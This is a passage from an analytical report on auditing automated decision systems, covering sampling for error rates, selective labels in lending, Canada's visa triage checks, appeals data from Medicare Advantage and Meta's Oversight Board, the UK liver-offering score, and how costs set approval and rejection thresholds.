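Official assessments can overlook the effects of waiting. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the impact assessment for Canada's visitor-visa software with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One applicant reported that the published processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Others had a job offer that would expire, or wanted their parents there for a birth. In its assessment, the immigration department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".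 The posts can't show that the software caused any of the delays, and people unhappy with their wait are probably more likely to post. But a committee that measured only errors would learn nothing about waiting.

### Rejected applicants whose outcome nobody sees

Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they reject. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe the outcome that a risk score was supposed to predict.

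*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two versions of the problem. In the first, the outcome exists for everyone but is hidden for people who were rejected. In the second, it exists only if the person is accepted. Loans fit the second version, while benefits mostly fit the first, because a benefits applicant is either eligible or not on the day they apply, whether or not anyone checks.

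The missing outcomes of rejected applicants can make a lender's model look much better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went at least three months into arrears, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. In a separate simulation, tests on previously accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the figure was 21% among new applicants.

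Monedo's random loans also allow a rough estimate of how often its rejections were wrong. Its past policies accepted 20–40% of applicants. Bad risks made up 66% of all applicants but only 39% of accepted ones, so they must have made up 73–84% of rejected ones. The remaining rejected applicants, roughly 16–27%, would have repaid. The lender could not have learned this from its ordinary loans.

The simplest way to check a sampled decision is to have a reviewer decide the file again. This works well for benefits and takes only the reviewer's time. For a rejected loan, however, the reviewer can only give an opinion on whether the applicant would have repaid. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in medicine, where doctors never learn whether some patients would have recovered after a cardiac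 arrest. It uses experts' judgements for those patients but evaluates their cases separately from those with a certain outcome. A committee overseeing loans could do the same, so that nobody mistakes opinions for repayment records.

A lender can also check its decisions against later outcomes. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses the credit reports of approved and rejected applicants to see whether they defaulted on other credit. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan product, and the rejected applicants defaulted more often. This method doesn't require giving anyone an unsuitable loan, but it is slow and involves monitoring the finances of people the lender has turned away. Paying a credit card on time is also only indirect evidence that someone would have repaid a different loan.

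The most direct evidence comes from approving a small random share of the people the system would reject. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, published by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes a lender that did something close to this. The trial covered 787 rejected applicants whom loan officers did not consider hopeless risks. Staff reconsidered a random portion of them and offered loans to 53% of that group, mostly for four months at an annual rate of 200%. The loans made a profit, though much less than loans to better applicants, so some of the original rejections had evidently been mistakes even from the lender's point of view. Six to twelve months later, the applicants who were reconsidered had better employment and income than those who were not. The men among them had fewer symptoms of depression but more stress. The trial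 excluded applicants whom the officers considered hopeless risks, so it shows nothing about them.

A lender near Manila randomised loan decisions only for applicants with middling scores. According to *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, the lender's scoring model gave each of them a preset chance of approval. J-PAL reports that the lender approved 1,272 and rejected 329. The design kept the lender away from the worst risks, but it also meant randomly rejecting some people the lender might otherwise have approved.

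Random approval can harm borrowers as well as lenders. About two-thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad, leaving the borrowers in arrears. A lender that approves loans at random should at least keep them small, exclude people who clearly can't afford them and avoid aggressive collection. Random approval is much harder to justify when other people bear the risk, as when a court releases defendants at random.

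The benefits agency could hold back a random share of rejection letters until a caseworker has decided each case. These applicants would wait a few more days, and any the system had wrongly rejected would get their benefits without having to appeal. The agency does not need to approve anyone at random, and it probably has no legal power to pay people it believes are ineligible.

Statistical methods can fill some of the remaining gap. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated how likely a loan to each rejected applicant was to go bad, then evaluated the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in predicting the share of bad loans from about 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. But they could check that improvement only because Monedo had made the random loans.

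### Canada's daily check on visa approvals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software since 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. Rules written by experienced officers first send complex applications to staff. A model then sorts the rest into three tiers. It approves the eligibility of the simplest, Tier 1, and leaves the other two to officers. An officer checks every applicant for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. The software can approve part of an application or defer it, but it never refuses anyone.

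Nalbandian interviewed government staff for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), which describes how the immigration department checked its model. Each day, 10% of Tier 1 applications went to officers who did not know that the model had approved them. The officers decided eligibility for themselves, and the department compared their decisions with the model's. The target was 99% agreement, which the model met from its launch until 19 February 2020.

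If the benefits agency sampled 10% of its approvals, it would read 7,000 files a year. With 1% disagreement, the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate would be about 1.2%. Daily results would be much less precise. Over 250 working days, the agency would check about 28 files a day, and a single disagreement would lower that day's agreement to 96%. If the true disagreement rate were exactly 1%, at least one disagreement would occur on about a quarter of days, so a 99% agreement target only makes sense over weeks or months.

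The Canadian sample covers approvals only. If the model became more cautious and deferred more people, agreement would probably rise while more applicants waited for an officer. The sample is also the main way to catch wrong approvals. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that officers can overturn an automated approval, but Nalbandian found that officers were told not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless their other checks turned up new information. Nalbandian worried that this would encourage them to assume the model was right.

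The published results are also old. In January 2022, the department updated both models and added a third for the rest of the world. That May, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) said only that "a certain percentage" of automated approvals went to full human review. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, names a committee of senior executives as the main oversight body but doesn't give a sampling or agreement rate. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the expanded system still meets the 99% target.

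Even 99% agreement would show only that the model, which learned partly from officers' past decisions, decides as they do, mistakes included.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when most decisions are right, a few mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 5% of the system's rejections are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 4% of files, whether the rejection was right or wrong. They will correctly mark 4.8% of all rejections as wrong and mistakenly mark another 3.8%. The audit will report an error rate of 8.6%, and almost half of the errors it counts will be rejections that were actually right.

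The usual protection is double review, in which two people decide each file separately and a third settles any disagreement. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 8% of files, so a sample of 200 rejections would need about 415 readings instead of 200. The committee could save time by giving a second reading only to every rejection the first reviewer marks as wrong and a random share of the others. Rereading none of the others would bias the result in the system's favour, as in Utah's pilot.

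When two reviewers disagree, sometimes neither has made a mistake, because the rules allow both answers. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. O'Herlihy and Català work at Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break the rules of the site or of one of its communities. They asked whether the written rules could support a model's decision, rather than whether it matched the moderator's. An AI reviewer received the post, the rules, past decisions and the model's proposed decision. It had to cite a rule and say whether the rules could also justify the opposite decision. It then graded the proposed decision as clearly supported by a rule, arguably supported, or unsupported.

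The test covered more than 193,000 past decisions, none of which the model had made live. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, the model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The AI reviewer found the model's decision unsupported by the rules in 1,311 of these cases (19.4%) and defensible in the rest. An ordinary comparison with moderators would have counted all 6,760 as the model's errors. It would also have missed the roughly 6% of cases in which the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the rules did not support.

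More detailed rules removed much of the ambiguity. For 37,286 decisions in one large community, the AI reviewer saw only the rules' titles, the titles with short descriptions, or the full text with examples and exceptions. The share of cases in which the rules could support either decision fell from 18.2% with titles alone to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text. For removals, it fell from 32% with titles alone to about 10% with either fuller version.

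There is little evidence for the AI reviewer's reliability. The human check covered only 30 cases, and the ratings from 121 people correlated fairly well (0.66) with the AI's. Reddit also benefits from a test that reclassifies four-fifths of its model's apparent errors. Still, distinguishing an ambiguous rule from a faulty model is useful for the benefits agency, because they need different repairs.

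How the committee counts cases in which the rules support either decision could determine whether the agency passes its audit. Suppose six of the 18 rejections that reviewers marked as wrong in April were such cases. If the committee counts only the other 12 as wrong, the upper confidence limit falls from 13% to about 9.6%, just under the risk limit, and the agency passes. The committee therefore needs to decide how to treat these cases before reviewers open any files. It should also report their number separately, or an operator could lower its error rate by keeping its rules vague. Either way, the six applicants should get a caseworker's decision, since the rules supported approving them as much as rejecting them.

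### Hiding the system's answer

Reddit's AI reviewer saw the decision it was checking, which is risky. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Green's evidence showed that people have a similar weakness.

Experienced staff don't always follow an automated score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions, in which reviewers saw one of two equally defensible scores for an applicant. There was little evidence that the choice of score affected their decisions. They may have paid little attention to the score because they also had essays and recommendation letters to read. A benefits reviewer who sees "rejected, score 0.97" at the top of a thin file might rely on the score much more.

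Canada's immigration department has used two safeguards to keep its software from swaying officers. According to Das and colleagues, the department's assessment of its visitor-visa system says that officers don't receive the software's analysis. For some work permits, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) says that officers do see how the tool sorted each application, and that the department trains them not to let this influence their decisions. In an audit, hiding the system's answer from reviewers is safer and takes very little effort.

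Removing the score and the decision letter may not hide the system's decision from a reviewer, because the reviewer may know that every file in the pile is a rejection. The agency should mix approvals, rejections and deferrals, and remove any notes that reveal the outcome.

If reviewers never see the system's answer and reasons, they may miss something the system detected, such as a second income on page 14. *Grounded but Not Immune* similarly found that making AI judges ignore earlier claims can remove helpful corrections along with harmful ones. The agency can avoid this problem by having reviewers record a decision before they see the system's answer and reasons, then letting them revise it in writing. If reviewers often switch to the system's answer without citing anything in the file, the committee should use their first decisions to estimate the error rate.

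## What complaints and unusual cases add

A reviewer who re-decides a sampled benefits file has the evidence and the rules, and can usually judge whether the outcome was right. But the applicant knows things the file leaves out. The rejection letter may have asked for "proof of income" without saying for which months, or the family may have lost its flat while it waited. A committee learns about such problems mostly from complaints.

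Complaints can also expose faults too rare for a sample to catch reliably. Suppose an error in merging records affects 10 of the agency's 10,000 rejections in a year. If the committee reads 200 randomly chosen rejections every quarter, it has a 43% chance of seeing none of the ten. If it sees one, that file will probably look like an isolated mistake. But if three of the ten families complain that the agency used a stranger's income, anyone who reads the three letters together will suspect the software.

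Reviewers would miss some faults even in a very large sample of decisions. If an applicant sends the wrong payslips because the agency's letter was unclear, a reviewer will find no proof of income and mark the rejection as correct. The agency discovers the problem only when the applicant appeals with the right payslips. Reviewers can also miss an unfair rule, because they apply the rule as written.

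Complaints are a poor measure of how often a system errs, though, because the people who complain are not a random group.

### Denials that nobody appealed

Prior authorisation by private Medicare Advantage insurers produces unusually full records of appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy nonprofit KFF, covers every insurer in the programme. The insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff.

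Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, so at least those were reversible. Another 3.6 million went unappealed. The reversible share is 9% if all of those would have survived an appeal and 98% if none would have. The overturn rate alone cannot narrow that range.

Some evidence suggests that the unappealed denials were not much sounder than the appealed ones, although patients with strong cases and determined doctors might be expected to appeal more often. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If only the early appeals had been strong, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. Kaiser Permanente's plans had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, 51%. If people appealed only the strongest cases, a low appeal rate should have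 gone with a high success rate.

Neither comparison is conclusive, because the mix of denied treatments may have changed since 2019, and Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from other insurers'. It is reasonable to suspect that many unappealed denials were reversible, but the evidence doesn't justify multiplying 4.1 million by 80.7% to conclude that 3.3 million were mistakes.

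A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had, since the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. The difference hardly matters to a patient who waited weeks for treatment, but it affects what the committee should fix. A better form or letter can address missing documents, while misread documents call for a better model. The agency's committee should therefore have staff record whether each reversal was due to a missing document or a misread one.

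The overturn rate also depends on who hears the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the individual insurance marketplaces. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. A high overturn rate may partly reflect a good appeals process, and an operator could lower its rate by refusing more appeals. In traditional Medicare, whose WISeR pilot has also drawn complaints, only 28.7% of first appeals succeeded in 2022.

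The 67% for 2025 covers six large insurers and only standard, non-urgent requests, of which they denied 12%. It is therefore not evidence that insurers have improved since 2024. Insurers only have to publish percentages, so, as KFF points out, one that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have received no appeals.

Overall denial rates can hide the treatments where denials do the most harm. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* reports substantially higher denial rates for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation or skilled nursing. Insurers have a lot of money at stake in these decisions, since traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility and $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility in 2023. Patients who have just left hospital may also be among the least able to fight a denial.

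An insurer could learn about unappealed denials by deciding a random sample of them again, as the benefits agency does with its rejections. The agency's April audit implied about 225 wrong rejections in the quarter, while 30 people won appeals. Even if all 30 reversals corrected real errors, appeals caught only about 13% of the wrong rejections, and about 195 wrongly rejected applicants did not appeal. The 25% overturn rate made the system look much worse than the audit's 9% error rate did, while the count of 30 successful appeals made it look much better.

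### Choosing and weighting flagged cases

A committee can look for unusual cases without waiting for complaints. At the benefits agency, staff might flag every rejection that would remove a household's only income and every approval for an exceptionally large payment. They might also flag cases where the score conflicts with the record, such as a score of 0.99 for a family the agency has supported for years, and cases that share an employer or a data source with recent successful appeals.

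The committee should write these criteria down before the quarter starts, or staff could choose cases that show the system at its best. It should also let complainants and caseworkers nominate cases, since they may notice a problem that no criterion anticipates. It should replace some criteria from time to time, because an operator that knows which files the committee will read has a reason to take special care over those and neglect the rest.

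Flagged cases can contribute to an error rate if the committee draws them at random from a complete list. Suppose staff flag 1,000 of the year's 70,000 approvals, and reviewers read half of the flagged cases and 0.5% of the other 69,000.

| Approvals | Number | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 |
| All others | 69,000 | 345 | 3 | 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 |
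| Total | 70,000 | 845 | 53 | 700 |

Reviewers found errors in 53 of 845 files, or 6.3%. That figure is far too high for the system as a whole because reviewers deliberately read a much larger share of the files flagged as suspicious. To correct for this, the committee divides the number of errors found in each group by the share of that group that reviewers read. Each error among the flagged files therefore counts as two, and each error among the others counts as 200. The estimated total is 700 errors, or 1.0% of approvals.

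Flagged files were more than ten times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. But six-sevenths of the estimated errors were in files that nobody flagged, so a committee that read only flagged cases would have missed them.

The estimate of 700 errors is also imprecise, because 600 of them come from just three files. One more such file would have raised the estimate to 900, and one fewer would have lowered it to 500. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 220 to 1,840 errors, or 0.3% to 2.6% of approvals.

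The committee could cut the estimate's margin of error by about a quarter, without hiring anyone, by moving 300 reviews from flagged files to ordinary ones. But reviewers would expect to find 20 errors among the flagged files instead of 50, and if staff chose well which files to flag, the 30 they missed would include some of the most harmful. The best split depends on whether the committee more urgently needs to find bad decisions or to know how common they are.

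If staff picked the 500 flagged files by hand, the committee would have to report the 50 errors separately and estimate an error rate only for the remaining files.

Software can also sort decisions before they take effect. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested a system that reviews appeals against prior-authorisation denials and assigns each one to one of four tiers. In two tiers the decision goes ahead, either without review or with a possible spot check. In the other two the system stops until a person has reviewed the case. Seck compared it with two general-purpose AI agents on 11 cases. The abstract reports 10 correct answers for the system but also describes two wrong ones. The system held its wrong answers for a person to review, while each of the two agents let five or six wrong answers go ahead with no warning.

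Eleven cases are too few to show that such a system would work in an insurer's office. But the simpler agents tended to reverse denials whether or not the patient met the criteria, and that result deserves a follow-up. If an insurer used an agent like that to decide appeals, the insurer's overturn rate would mostly measure the agent's bias.

### The Oversight Board and Meta's automated removals

The best-known appeals body of this kind is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to check its content moderation. People can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted the appeals process on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, but its recommendations about rules and enforcement are not binding.

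The Board chooses to hear the appeals it considers most likely to guide Meta's later decisions. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and decided about 50 cases. It has overturned Meta in most of its rulings, but it rules only on flagged cases, so the overturn rate can't be used to estimate how often Meta is wrong. The cases are useful because each one reveals something about the system that produced the decision.

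One of the Oversight Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian user's post showing symptoms of breast cancer. Instagram's software removed it in October 2020, although Meta's nudity rules allowed such pictures for raising awareness. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, but the Board still ruled on it in January 2021. It advised Meta to keep auditing a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, which the Board could not draw itself because it sees only appeals, and to reverse the mistakes and learn from them.

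A single well-chosen complaint can evidently help many people who never complained. Meta, for example, improved its software's ability to read text in images about breast cancer. By its own account, in one month of 2023 the change sent human reviewers more than 2,000 posts that the software would previously have removed.

A Colombian case exposed a different fault. Meta keeps banks of images that its staff have judged to break the rules, and its software automatically removes any post that matches one. Someone had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence to a bank. Of the people whose posts were removed, 215 appealed and 98% won. But the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the software kept removing new copies while staff restored old ones.

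A random sample of all Meta's removals would almost certainly have missed this one cartoon, but about 210 successful appeals concerned it. Meta's mistake was to treat each of these appeals as a separate correction when they all traced back to one database entry. In its 2022 ruling, the Board advised Meta to reassess banked images quickly when people often appeal their removal and win, and to publish error rates for the banks. The benefits agency needs a similar rule. For example, several successful appeals involving the same employer's data could trigger a check of every rejection that relied on those data.

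Meta does not have to follow the Oversight Board's recommendations. The Board has made more than 250, and by its own count 60% are implemented or in progress, which leaves roughly 100 that are neither.

In January 2025 Meta made a much larger change than any the Board had ordered. It announced that its software would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that for less severe violations it would generally act only after someone reported a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten recent removals might have been mistakes. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights.

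Higher thresholds should mean fewer wrong removals, the kind of error behind both the cancer post and the cartoon. But Meta now also has to rely on complaints to find many of the harmful posts, and those in closed groups, where most members may approve of them, are likely to draw few reports. A fall in appeals after such a change would suggest fewer wrong removals, but it wouldn't show how many harmful posts stayed up. To estimate that, Meta would need to sample posts that its software left alone.

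The Oversight Board has since made its case to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), published on 1 October. One lesson from the Board's own history for designing such oversight is that an appeals body can find a faulty image bank, but it needs a right to random samples to know how many other faults there are.

### Younger patients and the UK's liver-offering score

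In the UK, patients complained about a score that had a monitoring committee from the start. In March 2018 the National Liver Offering Scheme began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. Software gives most adults on the waiting list a Transplant Benefit Score for each available liver, using seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. The score is the patient's predicted survival with that liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

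The score ranks people and does not approve or reject them, but a patient who always ranks too low never receives an offer or a letter explaining why.

The complaint is about the score's time limit. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that it counts only the first five years of survival, because longer records were not readily available when developers built it. For example, a 30-year-old might live two and a half years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old might live six months without and 12 years with. The younger patient would gain 37.5 years and the older one 11.5. Under the five-year cap, those gains count as 2.5 and 4.5 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

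In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill on three standard measures. Their predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at about 1,600 days, because the cap leaves little room for a difference. Predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger, so in practice the score mostly measures how soon someone will die without one.

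A patient group had objected to the cap in 2015, three years before the scheme started. It warned that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people, and that long waits would damage their careers and family lives. The issue reached a wide audience only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered the score by accident. Meredith found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to become severely ill before they got priority.

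TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

The scheme also has a serious defence. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that advise on the scheme, but the finding fits how the score works. It directs livers to people who would otherwise die soon, and more of those people are old. After the change, death rates on the list became similar across age groups. On this view, younger patients wait longer because they are more likely to survive the wait.

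The scheme's early gains did not hold steadily. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10–11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the scheme may not have caused the worst results.

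### What the monitoring committee caught

According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, liver doctors formally monitored the scheme and gathered feedback from patients and professionals. They corrected some faults. In September 2019 an untested software change altered which patients appeared as candidates for a liver, and staff removed the change after eight days. In October 2022 the scheme updated the score's estimates. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, after the monitoring committee had discussed the issue.

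The 2022 update came after cancer patients had rarely received offers through the score in its first three years. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed why in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added liver cancer and changed nothing else. The score predicted that cancer would help these patients live longer without a transplant, so their chance of an offer fell. Real cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as others to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

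As with Robodebt, an audit that only checked the sums would have found nothing wrong. The fault wasn't obvious from the formula either, because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer. Attia and colleagues found it by inventing cases. Any committee can do the same by taking a real file, changing one fact that should move the result in a known direction, and checking that it does. At the benefits agency, for example, a lower income should never make an otherwise identical applicant look less eligible.

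Age was harder to judge, partly because the committee did have relevant data. The median age of people joining the list was 55 before the scheme and between 54 and 56 afterwards, but the mix of ages among those who received livers from brain-death donors changed significantly over the years. Whether that was a fault depended on the scheme's purpose. The NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* required the Liver Advisory Group, the doctors' body that advises on the scheme, to monitor equal access to transplants. It gave votes to the transplant centres and a representative for child patients, but none to adult patients. A committee of doctors monitoring deaths on the list could see the ages shift and still conclude that the scheme was working.

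Patients were complaining about what they suffered while waiting, which the mortality figures did not count. In April 2025 seven patient groups submitted a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). In it, one patient who had waited more than three years described being too ill to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who received a liver at 27, had made a secret plan to end their life if things got any worse. Both survived the wait, so the figures count them as successes.

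The groups chose these accounts, so they cannot show how common such suffering is, but even one is enough to show that the scheme was leaving out quality of life. The groups asked for quality of life to be included in the score and for the monitoring committee to continue, with patients involved.

The case against the five-year cap is strong, because the cap makes the score a bad measure of the benefit it is named after. But without the cap, the scheme would still be unfair to some people, because more livers would go to younger patients and some older people with months to live would die waiting. Predictions over 20 or 30 years would also be much less certain than predictions over five.

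### The review and its aftermath

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's September reply to the draft findings, describes recommendations that would address many of the complaints. The reviewers said the revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It should rank patients by need, including measures of quality of life where possible, and let patients and their doctors calculate a score themselves. They also wanted an appeals process immediately, without waiting for the new score.

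In the same reply, PSC Support said it was deeply concerning that the scheme had not implemented some previously agreed adjustments in more than five years. The monitoring doctors could evidently agree on a remedy and still wait years for it. The charity asked for those adjustments to be made before or alongside the redesign, and for the new scheme's IT systems to let staff make agreed changes quickly.

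In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, apparently the same Rowe who had helped to expose the cancer fault, would lead its implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant had also recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups and changed the rules so that meetings are valid only if patient partners are present. By then, patients had been warning about the cap for ten years.

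Until the new scheme is ready, younger patients' one way around the score is a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, because hospitals still choose who receives these. They have accounted for about a quarter of transplants since 2018, and some hospitals have given them to people the national ranking passes over. PSC Support wants hospitals to keep that discretion until the replacement scheme has been shown not to disadvantage another group.

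## Who should choose the thresholds, and how often they should change

The five-year cap in the UK's liver score put many younger patients behind older ones, though it looked like a technical setting. Whoever chooses the benefits agency's thresholds, which also look technical, must decide how bad each kind of error is.

### Deriving both thresholds from costs

Suppose a human review costs 1 unit and is always right, a wrong approval costs 20 units and a wrong rejection costs 10. If an applicant's probability of being ineligible is p, the expected costs are:

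approval = 20 × p

rejection = 10 × (1 − p)

deferral = 1

A review costs at least as much as approval when p is 0.05 or below, and at least as much as rejection when p is 0.90 or above. Between those scores, review by a caseworker is cheapest, so these costs produce exactly the agency's two thresholds. If a review cost more than about 6.7 units, it would never be cheapest, and the system would decide every case.

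This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two errors that are equally bad. ("Rejection" in the title means deferral, where the system declines to answer.) If deferring a case is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should decide only when one answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

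Anyone can also work backwards from a threshold to the judgement it implies about how bad each outcome is. The agency's thresholds make sense only if paying one ineligible household is twice as bad as turning away an eligible one. Many people would reverse that ratio. In April the committee raised the rejection threshold to 0.95 because of faulty wage data, but with perfect data it would have chosen the same figure if it had thought one wrong rejection was as bad as 20 reviews.

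| Assumption | Approve at or below | Reject at or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original costs | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| A wrong rejection costs 20, not 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The applicant's wait adds half a unit to each review | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers misjudge 4% of files | 0.071 | 0.827 |

Waiting for review is a burden on applicants, but counting that burden when setting thresholds makes review less attractive, so the system rejects more applicants automatically. Imperfect reviewers have the same effect. A committee that counts an extra burden to protect applicants should therefore check how doing so changes both thresholds.

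The rule also depends on good probabilities, but, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the system only needs to know which side of a threshold a case falls on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too pessimistic in objecting that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A score of 0.99 for someone whose true probability is 0.96 does no harm, but a score of 0.91 for someone whose true probability is 0.80 leads to an automatic rejection when a review would have been better. The committee should therefore check scores mainly near the two thresholds.

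### A proposal to approve more cases

An operator short of caseworkers might propose raising the approval threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. If 6,000 of the year's 20,000 deferred cases score between those figures, with an average 7% chance of ineligibility, approving them would save 6,000 reviews and add about 420 wrong approvals. The change is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong approval is worth less than about 14.3 reviews (6,000 ÷ 420). The agency's own figure is 20, so the change would cause a net loss equivalent to 2,400 reviews a year.

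The risk limit would not stop the change, because the share of approvals that are wrong would rise from 3% to about 3.3%, still below the limit of 5%. A risk limit caps the error rate but can't show whether a saving is worth the extra errors.

The break-even figure is also an average, so a change that saves money overall may save less than a smaller one. If a wrong approval cost as much as 12 reviews, the whole change would save money, but raising the threshold only to about 0.083 would save more, because each case above that score costs more to approve than to review. The committee should ask to see several possible thresholds instead of voting on one.

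### Who should weigh the errors

Statisticians are best qualified to do the calculations, such as estimating how many cases lie between two scores and how many errors a change in the threshold would cause. But their training gives them no special authority to decide how many families the agency may turn away to save caseworkers' time.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, distinguishes supervising a machine that pursues a shared goal, such as landing a plane safely, from running a system that affects people with competing interests. For the second kind of system, Rahwan argues, society has to settle the trade-offs and agree on who gains and who loses. A threshold for approving benefits applications involves such competing interests. Eligible applicants suffer from wrong rejections, taxpayers pay for wrong approvals, and everyone in the queue waits longer when the system defers more cases.

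Affected people know about harms that don't appear in any budget, such as losing a flat while waiting for an appeal. They also disagree with each other, as younger and older liver patients may well do, and the few who join a committee may not be typical. A survey can reach more of the public. Rahwan describes one on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars that had collected more than 30 million decisions. But most people who answer such a survey will never live with the result, so it can't replace hearing from applicants.

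Elected officials answer to voters and can weigh the cost of a shorter queue against other public spending. But they may want savings so much that they discount errors, as Australian ministers did with Robodebt, and they can't meet every time a data source breaks. Operators can act the same day and know how many files their staff can handle, but they often gain from loosening the system. Doctronic, for example, might gain from relaxing an AI that physicians found "overly cautious".

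The formula can guide how the work is divided. Elected officials, after hearing from applicants, should decide how much weight to give wrong approvals relative to wrong rejections, much as Virginia's legislature set an aim and left its sentencing commission to find the cut-off. The operator should supply the cost of a review. Statisticians should check the probabilities and calculate the thresholds. The standing committee should approve the thresholds and publish the weights and review cost used to calculate them.

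The committee would have to check the operator's figure for the cost of a review carefully, because the agency could move the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.80 by claiming that a review costs 2 units instead of 1. It could do this without openly arguing that errors matter less.

Another obstacle, according to Rahwan, is that lawyers and ethicists can't always express their expectations in a form engineers can use. Few politicians could defend a threshold of 0.90 over 0.93, but more could say how many hours of casework they would spend to avoid wrongly turning away one family.

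### One threshold or several

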